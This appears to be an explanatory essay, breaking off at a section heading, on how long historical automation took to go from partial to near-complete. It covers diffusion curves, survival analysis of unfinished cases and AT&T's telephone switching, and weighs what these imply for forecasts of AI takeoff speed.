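# How long historical automation took to go from partial to near-complete, and what it implies for AI takeoff forecasts

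## The question and how the duration is measured

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. A machine usually takes over part of a job first, where it is most profitable, and people keep doing the rest for years or decades before the machine does nearly all of it. Economic historians have measured how long this took in cotton picking, steelmaking, rail transport and much else. AI forecasters want a similar estimate of how many years will pass between AI being able to do a fifth of cognitive work and being able to do all of it.

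Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100 percent, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the human brain does or that a person could in principle do remotely, so even a plumber's work contains some. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to engineering and workflow, and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. Davidson calls the 20 percent starting point fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving could be enough to reach 5 percent, and by 50 percent AI might already be transforming the economy. The median duration in Davidson's simulations was about three years.

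That is very short compared with most of the history of machinery. But it describes what AI could do, and the simulations leave out the lag between developing an AI system and deploying it. Older machines such as looms and switchboards are useful here because many of their records cover the whole passage from partial to complete automation, or close to it, which nobody can yet observe for AI. They provide evidence about how fast employers replace people once a machine is good enough, and about what delays them. Whether AI will behave like the older machines is a separate and harder question. Even before that question arises, the comparison fails if the durations for AI and for older machines measure different things, which can easily happen.

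### Tasks, occupations and the machine share

A task is one step of production that a person or a machine can do, such as connecting a telephone call or picking a boll of cotton. An occupation is the set of tasks that one kind of worker does. The difference matters because censuses count occupations, not the tasks that machines take over. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes American telephone operators who looked up numbers, quoted rates, dealt with line trouble and wrote billing tickets in addition to connecting calls, so a machine that connects calls does only one of their tasks.

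The machine share is the fraction of the work that machines do at a given date. For a single task, it is a fraction of output, such as the percentage of the cotton crop that machines harvest. For a whole sector, it is a fraction of the sector's tasks, so it depends on how much weight each task gets. Davidson weights tasks by economic value. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how much of American growth since 1950 came from automation. They give every task in a sector equal weight because their model accounts for each task's importance elsewhere. The two methods can give very different results. If a sector has ten tasks and machines do only one, which accounts for 40 percent of the value, the machine share is 10 percent by the equal count and 40 percent by value. The period Davidson measures would then be well under way by value but not yet started by the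 equal count.

Partial automation here means that machines do at least roughly 10 to 20 percent of the work and people still do much of it. Near-complete automation means that machines do at least 90 percent. Both thresholds are largely arbitrary, so readers need to know which ones a source used before they can interpret its durations.

### Four dates that people confuse

Four events could reasonably count as the beginning or end of automation. Someone invents the machine, it becomes profitable to use for the task, it comes to do nearly all of the task, and, possibly much later, the occupation disappears.

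The gap between the first two dates is often long, and it passes before the machine does any appreciable share of anyone's work. *Time for a Change*, Grübler's essay on how innovations spread, follows the economist Joseph Schumpeter in separating invention, the first demonstration that something can work, from innovation, its first practical introduction. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago demonstrated controlled fission sixteen years before the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania began to sell nuclear electricity in 1958. Grübler cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations over two centuries in which the gap between invention and innovation was typically fifteen to forty years.

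A machine may not yet be profitable to use when it is first sold. Jones and Tonetti state that a cost-minimising firm uses a machine when it produces more of the task per dollar than a worker does. Suppose a machine for commercial laundries costs $40 an hour to run and folds 200 shirts in that time, or 5 per dollar. A worker who earns $15 an hour and folds 90 shirts produces 6 per dollar, so the laundry keeps the worker. If the wage rises to $20, the worker's figure drops to 4.5 and the laundry switches to the machine, even though the machine has not changed.

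The second date can therefore move for reasons unrelated to the technology. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri argue that this explains much of the slow spread of the farm tractor in the United States between 1910 and 1960, which other economists had attributed to imperfect credit markets, indivisible machines and other obstacles. Tractors kept improving over the period, and horses, which needed more labour, became relatively unprofitable only when farm wages rose. Their model reproduces the adoption curve well without including any obstacles to adoption. A long interval after the first sale is thus weak evidence that buyers were slow, because they may have correctly calculated each year that switching was not yet worthwhile.

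Suppose an engineer demonstrates the shirt-folding machine in year −30, and it first costs less than a worker in year −10. Machines fold 10 percent of all shirts in year 0 and 90 percent in year 16, and the last laundry eliminates the job of shirt folder in year 45. Counting from invention, it takes 20 years to reach profitability, 46 to reach near-complete automation and 75 to reach the end of the occupation. Counting from profitability, it takes 26 years to reach near-complete automation and 55 to reach the end of the occupation. The occupation ends 29 years after near-complete automation. All six durations differ from the 16 years in which the machines' share rises from 10 to 90 percent.

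In real cases, the possible start and end dates are spread just as widely. Almon Strowger invented the mechanical telephone switch in 1889, AT&T began recommending such equipment for large cities in 1917, and the last manual exchange in its network closed in 1978. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations* table still lists about 3,500 American telephone operators in 2025, with 2,500 projected for 2035.

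For a forecaster, the second date is the most important of the four and the hardest to establish. The adoption lag is the number of years between when a machine can do a task profitably and when it is used for that task. Davidson measures from when AI could profitably do a fifth of the tasks to when it could profitably do all of them, which can be called the capability takeoff. The impact takeoff is the same interval measured by the work AI has actually taken over. Nearly every historical series on machinery measures impact. Historians can count the bales of cotton that machines picked, but they can only estimate how many machines could have picked at a profit.

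### The S-shaped curve and the 10–90 lag

When researchers plot a machine share against time, the result often looks like a stretched letter S. The share creeps up at first, climbs fastest around the middle and flattens as it nears its ceiling. Grübler finds the shape in canals, in cars and even in the attacks on threshing machines in England in 1830. The usual formula for it is the logistic function. With s for the machine share at time t, and a ceiling of 100 percent,

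s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where m is the year in which the share reaches one half and k, the growth constant, sets how steep the curve is. An equivalent statement is that the share grows at the rate k × s × (1 − s). One common story behind this is imitation: growth is slow at first because there are few users to copy, and slow at the end because there are few non-users left to do the copying. Manuelli and Seshadri's tractors are a warning against taking the story for granted, since ordinary profit-seeking under changing prices produced an S as well.

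The formula is easier to handle in odds, the machine's part of the work divided by the people's part. Rearranging it gives

s / (1 − s) = e^(k(t − m))

so the odds grow by the same factor, e^k, every year. At a 10 percent share the odds are 1 to 9. At 90 percent they are 9 to 1. Between those two points they have multiplied by 81, and the time this takes is

10–90 lag = ln 81 / k ≈ 4.39 / k

This is the standard measure of duration in research on how technologies spread.

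In the shirt-folding example, machines fold half the shirts in year 8. The odds have risen ninefold in eight years, from 1/9 to 1, so k is ln 9 divided by 8, or about 0.27. Another ninefold rise, to 9, takes another eight years. The 10–90 lag is therefore 16 years, which agrees with the date already given for 90 percent.

The same curve gives quite different durations for other pairs of thresholds.

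| Machine share | Year reached | Years since 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −8.7 | |
| 10% | 0 | |
| 20% | 3.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 16.0 | 13.0 |
| 99% | 24.7 | 21.8 |
| 99.9% | 33.1 | 30.2 |

Going from 20 to 90 percent takes about 13 years, and going from 90 to 99 percent takes almost 9 more. Each further "nine", such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, adds over eight years. A logistic curve never reaches 100 percent, so it gives no finite time for going from 20 to 100. A forecaster who applies a historical curve to Davidson's question therefore has to choose what percentage counts as "all". In this example, choosing 99.9 percent instead of 90 more than doubles the duration.

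Grübler collected 265 cases of technological, economic and social change in the United States. The mean 10–90 lag was 41 years, with a standard deviation of 42, and the most common values lay between 15 and 30. A long tail of very slow changes, some of which took two or three centuries, raises the mean. Cars replaced horses on American roads in 12 years. The canal network took 31 years to grow from 10 to 90 percent of its full length, the railways 55 and surfaced roads 64. Manuelli and Seshadri cite other studies with an average of 15 years for a group of 21 innovations, 54 years for steam locomotives, 25 for diesels and between 4 and 12 for hybrid corn. These figures give a sense of scale, but they are a poor base rate for automation because Grübler's sample includes changes such as the spread of literacy and the decline of infant mortality, and canals mostly do not replace a person at a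 task.

Grübler measures from 10 to 90 percent of the level at which a technology finally settles, not of the whole task. For canals, that level was about 4,000 miles. If the shirt folder could handle only plain shirts, and so levelled off at 60 percent of the total, its lag in Grübler's sense would still be 16 years. But the machine share would rise only from 6 to 54 percent in that time, and near-complete automation would never come. A published lag can therefore be used as a duration of automation only if the technology's final level was close to the whole task.

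Not every history follows the S-curve, either. *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008) timed the spread of the mechanical cotton picker by the share of the crop that machines harvested. The United States as a whole passed 10 percent in 1951 and took about 16 more years to reach 90 percent, but Heinicke and Grove note that the curve lacked the usual S-shape. Without that shape, there is no single k to estimate. One can still read the two dates from the data, as they did, but extending the curve past the last observation becomes guesswork.

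In their figures, the measured duration also depends on the geographic unit. The 10–90 lag was 11 years for the western states, 14 for the states around the Mississippi Delta, 9 for the Southeast and 8 for the Carolinas. The national lag is longer than any of these because the regions started at different times: the West reached 10 percent in 1951, the Southeast in 1960. Regions that start early make the national series reach 10 percent sooner, and regions that start late make it reach 90 percent later. A national or global series can therefore show slow automation even if each place automated quickly once it began. The choice of threshold also affects how large a delay there is to explain in the Southeast. At 10 percent, the Delta trailed the West by two years and the Southeast trailed the Delta by seven; at 20 percent, both gaps were about four years.

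### The automation rate

A second measure looks at speed from the side of the people. Jones and Tonetti define the automation rate as the change in the machine share over a year divided by the share that people still do. With their definition in the notation used above,

automation rate = (ds/dt) / (1 − s)

If machines do 40 percent of the tasks this year and 43 percent next year, they have taken over 3 of the remaining 60 percentage points, a rate of 5 percent a year.

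Near the ends of an S-curve, this measure and the plain yearly change differ greatly. The shirt folder's share rises from 10 to 12.8 percent in the year after year 0, and from 87.2 to 90 percent in the year before year 16. Both gains are 2.8 points, but machines take over about 3 percent of the remaining human work in the first case and about 22 percent in the second. On a logistic curve the automation rate at any instant equals k × s, so it climbs throughout and approaches k, here 27 percent a year. People who still have the task therefore lose it at the fastest rate near the end, when the overall curve is flattening.

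If the automation rate is constant, the curve has a different shape because the human share falls by the same fraction every year. A constant rate of about 13.7 percent also takes the machine share from 10 to 90 percent in 16 years, but the share reaches 70 percent by year 8, compared with 50 percent on the logistic curve. It then takes nearly 17 more years to go from 90 to 99 percent, compared with 9 on the logistic curve. Two histories with the same 10–90 lag can therefore support quite different forecasts of the last tenth, and the lag alone is not enough to determine which forecast applies.

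Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of work left to people in American private business has shrunk by an average of about 1.7 percent a year since 1950, a rate that halves it roughly every 41 years. They had a language model list tasks and label each one as automated or not in each decade, so the estimate depends on those labels. It also describes a whole economy, in which some tasks may have been automated within a few years and others not at all.

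### Common errors

Counting from invention can make automation look much slower. International Harvester began commercial production of its spindle cotton picker in 1948, after inventors had spent decades trying to build a working machine. It took about 19 years to go from commercial production to a 90 percent share, and 16 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. Including the earlier decades correctly measures the time from idea to mechanised harvest, but that figure should not be compared with Davidson's three years, which begin when AI can already do a fifth of the work.

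Employment figures are also misleading, though less obviously, because an industry can need more workers even as each unit takes less human work. Machines make the product cheaper, so buyers want more of it. Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, found this pattern in two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars. Manufacturing jobs grew along with productivity for a century or more because demand responded strongly to lower prices, and fell only later, when demand was closer to being satisfied.

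The shirt folder shows how large the error can be. If the number of shirts doubles every eight years and people keep folding at the same speed, human work rises from 90 units in year 0 to about 107 in year 5, and is still at 100 in year 8, when machines fold half of all shirts. It does not drop below its starting level until nearly year 10. An observer with only employment data would date the start of automation to that year, when the machine share is already above 60 percent, and would then record an abrupt collapse to 40 units in year 16. When demand falls, the observer would make the opposite mistake and attribute job losses to a machine that has hardly spread.

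The share of firms that automate is also a poor measure of the share of output that is automated. Feigenbaum and Gross note that automation tends to reach large units first, because they can spread a fixed cost over more production. Suppose ten large laundries out of a hundred fold 60 percent of the shirts, and only those ten install machines, which they use for every shirt. Machines then fold 60 percent of the shirts, but only 10 percent of firms have automated. Surveys of whether a firm owns any machine at all can instead overstate automation. If all hundred laundries buy a machine and fold a tenth of their shirts on it, every firm counts as an adopter, but machines fold only 10 percent of the shirts. Counts of adopting countries have the same weakness. Grübler repeats a finding from 1936 that 37 independent states took close to fifty years to follow England in issuing postage stamps, but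 this doesn't show how many letters in any of those states carried one.

The last error comes from rounding at the end of the curve. Historical tables often give shares in round numbers, so "100 percent" can mean a true share somewhat below 100. If a table rounds to the nearest ten, the shirt folder reaches "100" at a true share of 95 percent, in year 19. With rounding to the nearest five it gets there in year 21, and with rounding to the nearest whole percent in year 27. Only the rounding differs between the three tables, and some shirts are still folded by hand when each first shows 100 percent. This matters a good deal when comparing the duration with a forecast of AI that can do all cognitive tasks, because the rounding may have removed the tasks that take longest to automate.

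## Choosing cases without counting only the finished ones

Lists of jobs that machines abolished tend to include the lamplighter, the elevator operator and the switchboard operator. Because these lists include only jobs that have ended, they cannot show how often automation runs to completion. The durations are also too short, because slow automations are more likely to be still under way and therefore left out. A task that machines began to take over in 1980, for example, can appear only if they have finished taking it over.

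An unfinished case is a task whose automation has begun but has not reached the end threshold. Its duration is unknown but must exceed the years since automation began, and an estimate that leaves the case out loses that information.

### What unfinished cases do to the average

Suppose a historian picks ten tasks in which machines have passed a 10 percent share and times how long each takes to reach 90 percent. Five reached it after 10, 15, 20, 25 and 40 years. The other five have not reached it after 12, 30, 50, 60 and 70 years. The finished tasks took 22 years on average. Treating the unfinished tasks as if they reached 90 percent today raises the average to 33 years, which is still too low, because each of them will take longer than it has so far and some may never finish.

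Survival analysis handles this properly. Medical statisticians use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Its standard tool, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, estimates the share of cases still unfinished after t years:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) over all finishing times tᵢ up to t

Here nᵢ is the number of tasks still unfinished and under observation just before tᵢ, and dᵢ is the number that finished at tᵢ.

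| Years since 10 percent | Tasks still under observation | Tasks finishing | Share still unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 15 | 8 | 1 | 79% |
| 20 | 7 | 1 | 68% |
| 25 | 6 | 1 | 56% |
| 40 | 4 | 1 | 42% |

The task with 12 years of history is included at year 10 but drops out before year 15, because nobody knows whether it will be finished by then. The unfinished share falls below one half at year 40, so the median duration is 40 years, twice the median of the five finished tasks. The method gives no mean here because 42 percent of tasks are still unfinished when the record ends.

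The estimate also assumes that tasks with short histories of automation will progress like those with long ones. If people automated the easy tasks first and have only recently started on the hard ones, the estimate will be too short.

A sample can also have the opposite bias and include too many slow tasks. Suppose the historian lists every task that was partly automated in 1950. A task that takes 50 years to automate is ten times as likely to be on the list as one that takes 5. The historian can correct for this by counting each task only from the age it had reached in 1950. A task that passed 10 percent in 1930 would enter the calculation at year 20.

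### Bessen's count of census occupations

Census officials do not compile their lists of occupations with automation in mind. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) traced what had become of each detailed occupation in the 1950 US census by 2010. He linked the 1950 titles to later classifications using a mapping from IPUMS, a project that makes census records comparable across years. Officials fold an occupation into a broader one when it becomes too small, so a missing title does not prove that the work has disappeared. Bessen therefore checked every title that officials had renamed or merged.

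He gives three reasons why occupations disappeared. Demand for the service fell, as it did for boardinghouse keepers; the technology became obsolete, as happened to telegraph operators; or machines took over the work, which he considers the main cause only for elevator operators. His October 2016 text counts 271 occupations, while Quartz, a business news site, reported 270. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* lists 32 occupations lost to falling demand, five to obsolescence and one to automation. On those figures, 232 of the 270, or 86 percent, survived.

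Assigning causes takes some judgement. The loss of telegraph operators, for example, could count as automation, since newer machines arguably took over their work. But counting all five obsolete occupations as automated would raise the total only from one to six, about 2 percent of the list, so machines very rarely eliminated a whole occupation in those sixty years.

That finding is about the end of occupations, which can come decades after machines do 90 percent of a task. Bessen stresses that automation was extensive during the period but nearly all of it was partial. An occupational title survives as long as enough people do any of its tasks, so broad titles outlast narrow ones. For example, a census might eventually record the disappearance of shirt folders if it counted them separately, but not if it counted them among laundry workers. The count also has no start dates, so nobody can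 derive a 10–90 lag from it. It also omits occupations that machines eliminated before 1950 and any that appeared after 1950 and vanished before 2010.

Bessen also cites a well-known 2013 forecast in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, with a group of machine learning researchers, judged 37 occupations to be fully automatable with the technology of the time, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. None of them had been completely automated by 2016, when Bessen revised his paper. He infers that the judgement was wrong or that there were large obstacles to automation. But in a survival analysis, those 37 would be unfinished cases with only three years of history, which is very little evidence either way.

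### Grübler's 265 cases

The best-known collection of durations is Grübler's 265 American cases, which have a mean 10–90 lag of 41 years. He published them in 1991 in the article *Diffusion: Long-Term Patterns and Discontinuities*. Grübler and his colleagues at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria had studied 117 of the cases themselves, and those averaged 57.5 years. He then added every other case he could find for which someone had already estimated the speed of the spread. These 148 additions must have averaged about 28 years. Grübler explains that they include more of the short processes from the decades after the Second World War. Adding them lowered the mean by more than 16 years.

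Most of the cases are not strictly automation. They cover energy, transport, manufacturing, agriculture, household goods, communication and military technology, as well as social changes such as the spread of literacy. The cases closest to automation are substitutions, in which one technique takes over work from another. Grübler found that substitutions in American steelmaking took from under two decades, for the replacement of the crucible process, to nearly seven decades, for the rise of the electric arc furnace. Even in these cases, a new furnace mainly replaced an old one, and how many workers it replaced is a separate question.

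Grübler's figures also leave out failures, because a technique that never spread has no 10–90 lag. He remarks that a realistic history of innovation would consist mostly of non-starters. For example, nineteenth-century American inventors and entrepreneurs registered more than a thousand patents for devices to stop wood-burning locomotives from throwing sparks and starting fires. None solved the problem, which ended only when diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam. Such failures matter less to a forecaster who measures from a 20 percent share, since a technique that does a fifth of the work has already begun to spread. Leaving out techniques that reached 20 percent and then stalled matters more, and Grübler's figures don't show how many there were.

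### Mansfield's twelve industrial innovations

In 1961 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a study much closer to the decisions of employers. He tracked the spread of twelve major innovations among large firms in the American bituminous coal, iron and steel, brewing, and railroad industries. All but one involved heavy equipment that cut costs. Stokey's *Technology Diffusion* (2018) reports that it took 7.8 years on average for half of the firms to adopt an innovation, with a range from 0.9 to 15 years. According to Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, an innovation's profitability and the size of the investment it required accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in the speed of adoption.

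The 7.8 years run from the first firm's adoption to the halfway mark, so comparing them with a 10–90 lag requires a conversion. If an industry has twenty large firms, the first adopter is 5 percent of the total. On a logistic curve, the odds of adoption then rise from 1/19 to 1 over 7.8 years, which gives k = ln 19 / 7.8, or about 0.38, and a 10–90 lag of roughly 12 years.

Those 12 years still describe adoption by firms, and a firm counts as an adopter from its first machine. Metcalfe reports that when Mansfield later studied 30 randomly chosen railroads, over 70 percent had needed more than eight years to switch entirely to diesel locomotives, and 10 percent had needed more than 14. The share of output produced with the new machines therefore rises later than the share of firms using them. Estimates of the 10–90 lag for the locomotives themselves differ. Grübler gives 12 years for diesel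 and electric locomotives replacing steam, while Manuelli and Seshadri cite studies that found 25 years for diesels.

Mansfield's sample is also skewed towards fast adoption. He chose innovations already known to be important, which leaves out the disappointing ones, and he looked only at large firms, which tend to automate first.

### How long technologies take to reach a country

Economists who compare countries have assembled far larger samples, but they measure how long a technology takes to reach a country, not how long it takes to go from partial to near-complete use. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003, from steamships and railways to MRI scanners and the internet. Its "adoption lag" is the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. "Arrival lag" is a clearer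 name here, because the period ends when people in that country begin to use the technology and may start long before it is profitable there.

Comin and Hobijn infer the arrival dates from the shape of each country's usage curve rather than observing them directly. The curve rises steeply after a technology arrives, then bends towards a steadier path. If it is still steep and bending at a given date, the technology probably arrived not long before. For steam and motor ships, they estimate arrival in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

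The method gave usable estimates for only 836 of 1,278 country-technology pairs. Most of the other estimates dated adoption to more than ten years before the technology was invented. Among the usable pairs, the mean arrival lag was 47 years, the median 35 and the standard deviation 39. In the journal version, Comin and Hobijn (2010) put the mean at 45.

Later samples give very similar results. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found a mean of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended the data to 31 technologies, including solar power and mobile networks, and found a mean of 41 years and a median of 36. The middle 80 percent of its estimates range from 7 to 81 years.

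These means are close to Grübler's 41 years only by coincidence. A country can have an arrival lag of 80 years and a 10–90 lag of 10, or the reverse. Citing the 45-year figure as the time automation takes confuses the wait before the machine share starts to grow with the growth itself.

### Whether the lags have shortened

Arrival lags seem at first to strongly support the common claim that technology now spreads faster than it used to. Comin and Hobijn found that a technology invented ten years later took 4.3 fewer years on average to reach countries, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. In the extended data of Fink and colleagues, the mean arrival lag falls from 117 years for mechanical spindles to 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. The decline is uneven. Solar power, which dates from 1954, took 56 years on average, and electric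 cars, which they date to 1973, took 37.

Part of the decline could come from leaving out unfinished cases. Suppose that in every era a third of technologies take 10 years to arrive, a third take 30 and a third take 60, and that an observer in 2020 averages the ones that have arrived. For inventions of 1940 the average is 33 years. For inventions of 1980 it is 20, because the slowest third has not arrived yet. For inventions of 2005 it is 10. The average falls by more than two thirds even though technologies take as long to arrive as before.

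The real samples can have the same problem. Comin and Hobijn required more than ten annual observations for each country-technology pair, and their data end in 2003, so a country that first used personal computers in the late 1990s was unlikely to be included. In Fink and colleagues' data, the arrival lag for 4G cannot exceed 14 years, because the technology dates from 2009 and the series ends in 2023.

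Some of their estimates at the older end also look odd. The median, 90th percentile and 99th percentile are all 69 years for tractors and all 51 years for fertiliser. Both figures point to 1961, which looks more like the year the statistics begin than the year much of the world took up both.

Still, the slope before 1950 is hard to explain this way, because technologies that old had at least half a century to arrive. The wait before first use has probably become shorter, but these estimates don't establish by how much.

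Evidence for a faster spread afterwards is much weaker. Grübler concludes that no individual technology spreads faster than in the past, other things being equal. The average rate of change in his sample rises over time, but he warns that this could be solely because researchers have documented more short processes close to the present. Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries have caught up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrive, but have fallen further behind in how intensively they use them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) interprets earlier work by the same two economists to mean that the time from invention to wide use within a population may have grown.

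Fink and colleagues report that poorer countries are catching up in the use of technologies invented after 1990, but their result is about availability. The only technologies in that group are three generations of mobile network, and the data count the people within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

Late adopters often move quickly. Cars spread faster in countries that adopted them late than they had in the United States, though Grübler notes that ownership levelled off at fewer cars per person. The cotton picker also took over faster in the Southeast than in the Delta states, which had started earlier. A short lag in a place that started late may reflect what early adopters had already learned, so it is poor evidence that adoption was faster in that period overall.

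Davidson's interval begins when AI could readily do a fifth of cognitive work. The wait for a first use is over by then, so shorter arrival lags don't justify shortening a historical estimate of the years that follow.

### A fair sample and a starting base rate

A historian who wanted a sound base rate for automation could build one in five steps.

1. Write down the list of tasks before finding out what happened to any of them. An old census or manual of job descriptions will do as a source, and drawing tasks from it at random is safer than choosing them.
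2. Fix the start and end thresholds, the measure and the region. Then record the year in which each task crossed each threshold. If a task had already crossed the first one when the source appeared, record how long ago.
3. Keep every task that has started but not finished, with its years so far and its latest machine share. Count the tasks that machines have not begun separately.
4. When a task disappears because people stopped wanting the product, treat it as leaving observation in that year. It should not count as a completed automation.
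5. Report the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles of the survival estimate, along with the number of unfinished cases. If the estimate does not reach the 90th percentile, say so instead of extending the curve.

None of the studies above did all of this for tasks. Grübler's sample is the best available starting point because it is large and measures the right kind of interval, but it needs a correction for what it omits. Durations cannot be negative and have a long upper tail, so a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve, is a reasonable approximation. With the sample's mean of 41 years and standard deviation of 42, the distribution has a median of about 29 years. One case in ten takes less than 10 years, and one in ten takes more than 85. The most common 15-year band is 15 to 30 years, as in the actual sample.

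A forecaster should therefore start from about 30 years for the 10–90 lag of a single technique in one country, with an 80 percent range of roughly 10 to 85. Measuring from 20 percent instead shortens these figures by a little under a fifth on a logistic curve, to a median of about 23 years and a range of 8 to 69. Mansfield's results justify moving towards the lower end for a machine that large firms buy mainly to cut costs. The figure should be higher for a whole sector, since its tasks start at different times.

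Including stalled cases can only lengthen the estimate. If one in five techniques that pass 10 percent never reaches 90, the median for all techniques that pass 10 percent rises from 29 years to about 38, and the 90th percentile is undefined because a fifth of them never finish.

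## Delay from connected tasks: telephone switching and factory electricity

One technique can take 10 years and another 85, and a base rate of about 30 years does not explain the difference. One cause of delay is that a task may be connected to many others, so automating it also requires changes in work that the machine does not do. Telephone switching is the best documented example because one company ran most of the American network for decades and kept its records. Feigenbaum and Gross used those records to study why a company with ample capital and its own equipment factory took so long to adopt a machine it knew well.

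AT&T owned the regional telephone companies of the Bell System. It installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, thirty years after Almon Strowger invented the mechanical switch. Dial telephones made up 32 percent of the system's telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed on 4 June 1978.

### What operators did

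Before dial telephones, a caller told an operator which number to connect. In a large city, an "A" operator took the request and usually passed it to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection. At busy times, an A operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000. The A operator also timed the call for billing. Separate operators handled long-distance calls, enquiries and line trouble.

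In the industry's early decades, operators also acted somewhat like personal assistants. *Goodbye, Operator* (Price 2019) describes operators who knew their 50 to 100 assigned customers by name. They took messages, made wake-up calls, gave out the weather and sports scores, and sent for the police or a doctor. A switch could only connect calls, so customers had to get the other services from someone else or give them up. Bell's managers also disliked the dial because it made customers do work that operators had done for them.

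### What had to change with the switch

Telephone numbers were one obstacle. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but a dial with ten positions cannot transmit a name. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the digits, so callers could dial three characters for the exchange. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might have been impossible without this small invention.

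Every telephone on the exchange then needed a dial, and every customer needed a new directory. AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary had to learn to make switches in large numbers. At the exchange, crews installed the equipment and rewired the lines, sometimes in a new building. Old and new exchanges had to work together for years, because large cities converted one neighbourhood at a time. Time's *Business* column explained in the mid-1920s that callers with dial telephones still had to dial an operator to reach someone on a manual exchange.

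Since operators no longer heard every call, managers needed other ways to monitor calls, prepare bills and handle emergencies. They hired people to maintain the switches and found temporary operators for the months before the change. Their accountants had to account for a large investment in equipment in place of a large wage bill, and regulators had to approve any resulting change in telephone rates. AT&T taught customers to dial through newspaper and radio advertisements, demonstrations and, according to AT&T's *100 years ago*, a 1936 instructional film shown in cinemas the week before a town changed over. Some customers were annoyed at having to dial their own calls.

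Feigenbaum and Gross found in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2020) that preparing one telephone exchange for automatic switching typically took two to three years. The changeover then took a few minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday, when technicians cut the wires to the switchboard and connected them to the machine.

Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the difficulty of automating telephone switching to the links between switching and the rest of the business. They reject the explanation that the difficulty came from the operator's job, which combined switching with tasks that no machine could do, because telephone companies had little trouble giving those tasks to other workers once the switch arrived.

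### A model of a task that touches all the others

Feigenbaum and Gross use the name "integral task" for a task that interacts with every other one. In their model, a firm carries out n activities. Each activity has a task of its own and also uses the integral task, and either people or machines can do each task. The cost of activity i is

g(i) = 1 − ½α(γ₀ + γᵢ) − β × [γ₀ = γᵢ]

Here γ₀ is 1 if a machine does the integral task and 0 if people do it, and γᵢ is defined the same way for the activity's own task. The firm saves α/2 for each of the two tasks it mechanises. It saves a further β if both tasks use the same kind of technology, since the bracket equals 1 when they match and 0 when they do not. Feigenbaum and Gross add up the costs of all n activities and multiply the sum by n to represent the growing complexity of a larger operation. Mechanising each task also requires a fixed investment,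 θ.

Suppose the firm has ten activities, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.15.

| What the firm mechanises | Cost per unit of output | In this example | Investments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1 − β)n² | 85 | 0 |
| Only the integral task | (1 − ½α)n² | 90 | 1 |
| Everything | (1 − α − β)n² | 65 | 11 |

If the firm mechanises only the integral task, its unit cost rises from 85 to 90, so it would lose money even if the machine were free. This happens whenever β is greater than half of α. Mechanising everything saves 20 per unit but takes eleven investments. If each costs 1,000, a firm with fixed output would need to produce at least 550 units to recover the money. Such a firm can sensibly do nothing for decades and then mechanise everything at once, either because the machines have improved or because its market has grown.

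If matching technology is worth less, the firm can mechanise in stages. With β = 0.05, the three unit costs are 95, 90 and 75, so mechanising the integral task alone saves 5 per unit.

Feigenbaum and Gross's model shows how connected tasks can delay automation, but they do not estimate α or β for AT&T, so it can't show how many of the thirty years before Norfolk came from this cause. Some of those years passed because the machine was not yet good enough. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it did not save much money or improve service. Manual switching had become fast, accurate and dependable by 1905, according to a company history that Feigenbaum and Gross quote. The machines did not match operators on speed and errors until the late 1910s. A forecaster who measures the delay from when a machine can do the task at a profit should therefore leave out most of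 the period before about 1917, even in large cities.

### Evidence from the workforce

The census recorded occupations, although no complete record exists of the changes in billing or buildings. Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for reports of changeovers and combined them with AT&T's own list for large cities. They then studied telephone employment in 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people, of which 261 changed over before the 1940 census. They compared employment before and after the change in those 261 cities with employment in cities that had not changed over, adjusting for population and for trends in each state.

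After a changeover, the number of female operators fell by about 36 percent (0.44 on a logarithmic scale), though Feigenbaum and Gross describe the drop as nearly half. The number of clerks rose by about 10 percent, electrical engineers by 14 percent and managers by 9 percent, while the number of electricians fell by about 10 percent. The remaining operators were on average a year and a half older. Total employment in the industry fell by roughly a quarter, and there were about 13 fewer workers per manager.

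These results are good evidence that the changeover affected much more than the switchboard, and other statistical methods gave similar estimates. But the results describe what happened once a city changed over, and the reorganisation that came with the machines may not have delayed their adoption. The evidence for delay comes from AT&T's internal documents and the two to three years that each exchange took to prepare. That preparation time cannot account for the six decades between Norfolk and Catalina, since many exchanges could prepare at the same time.

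### Large cities and small exchanges

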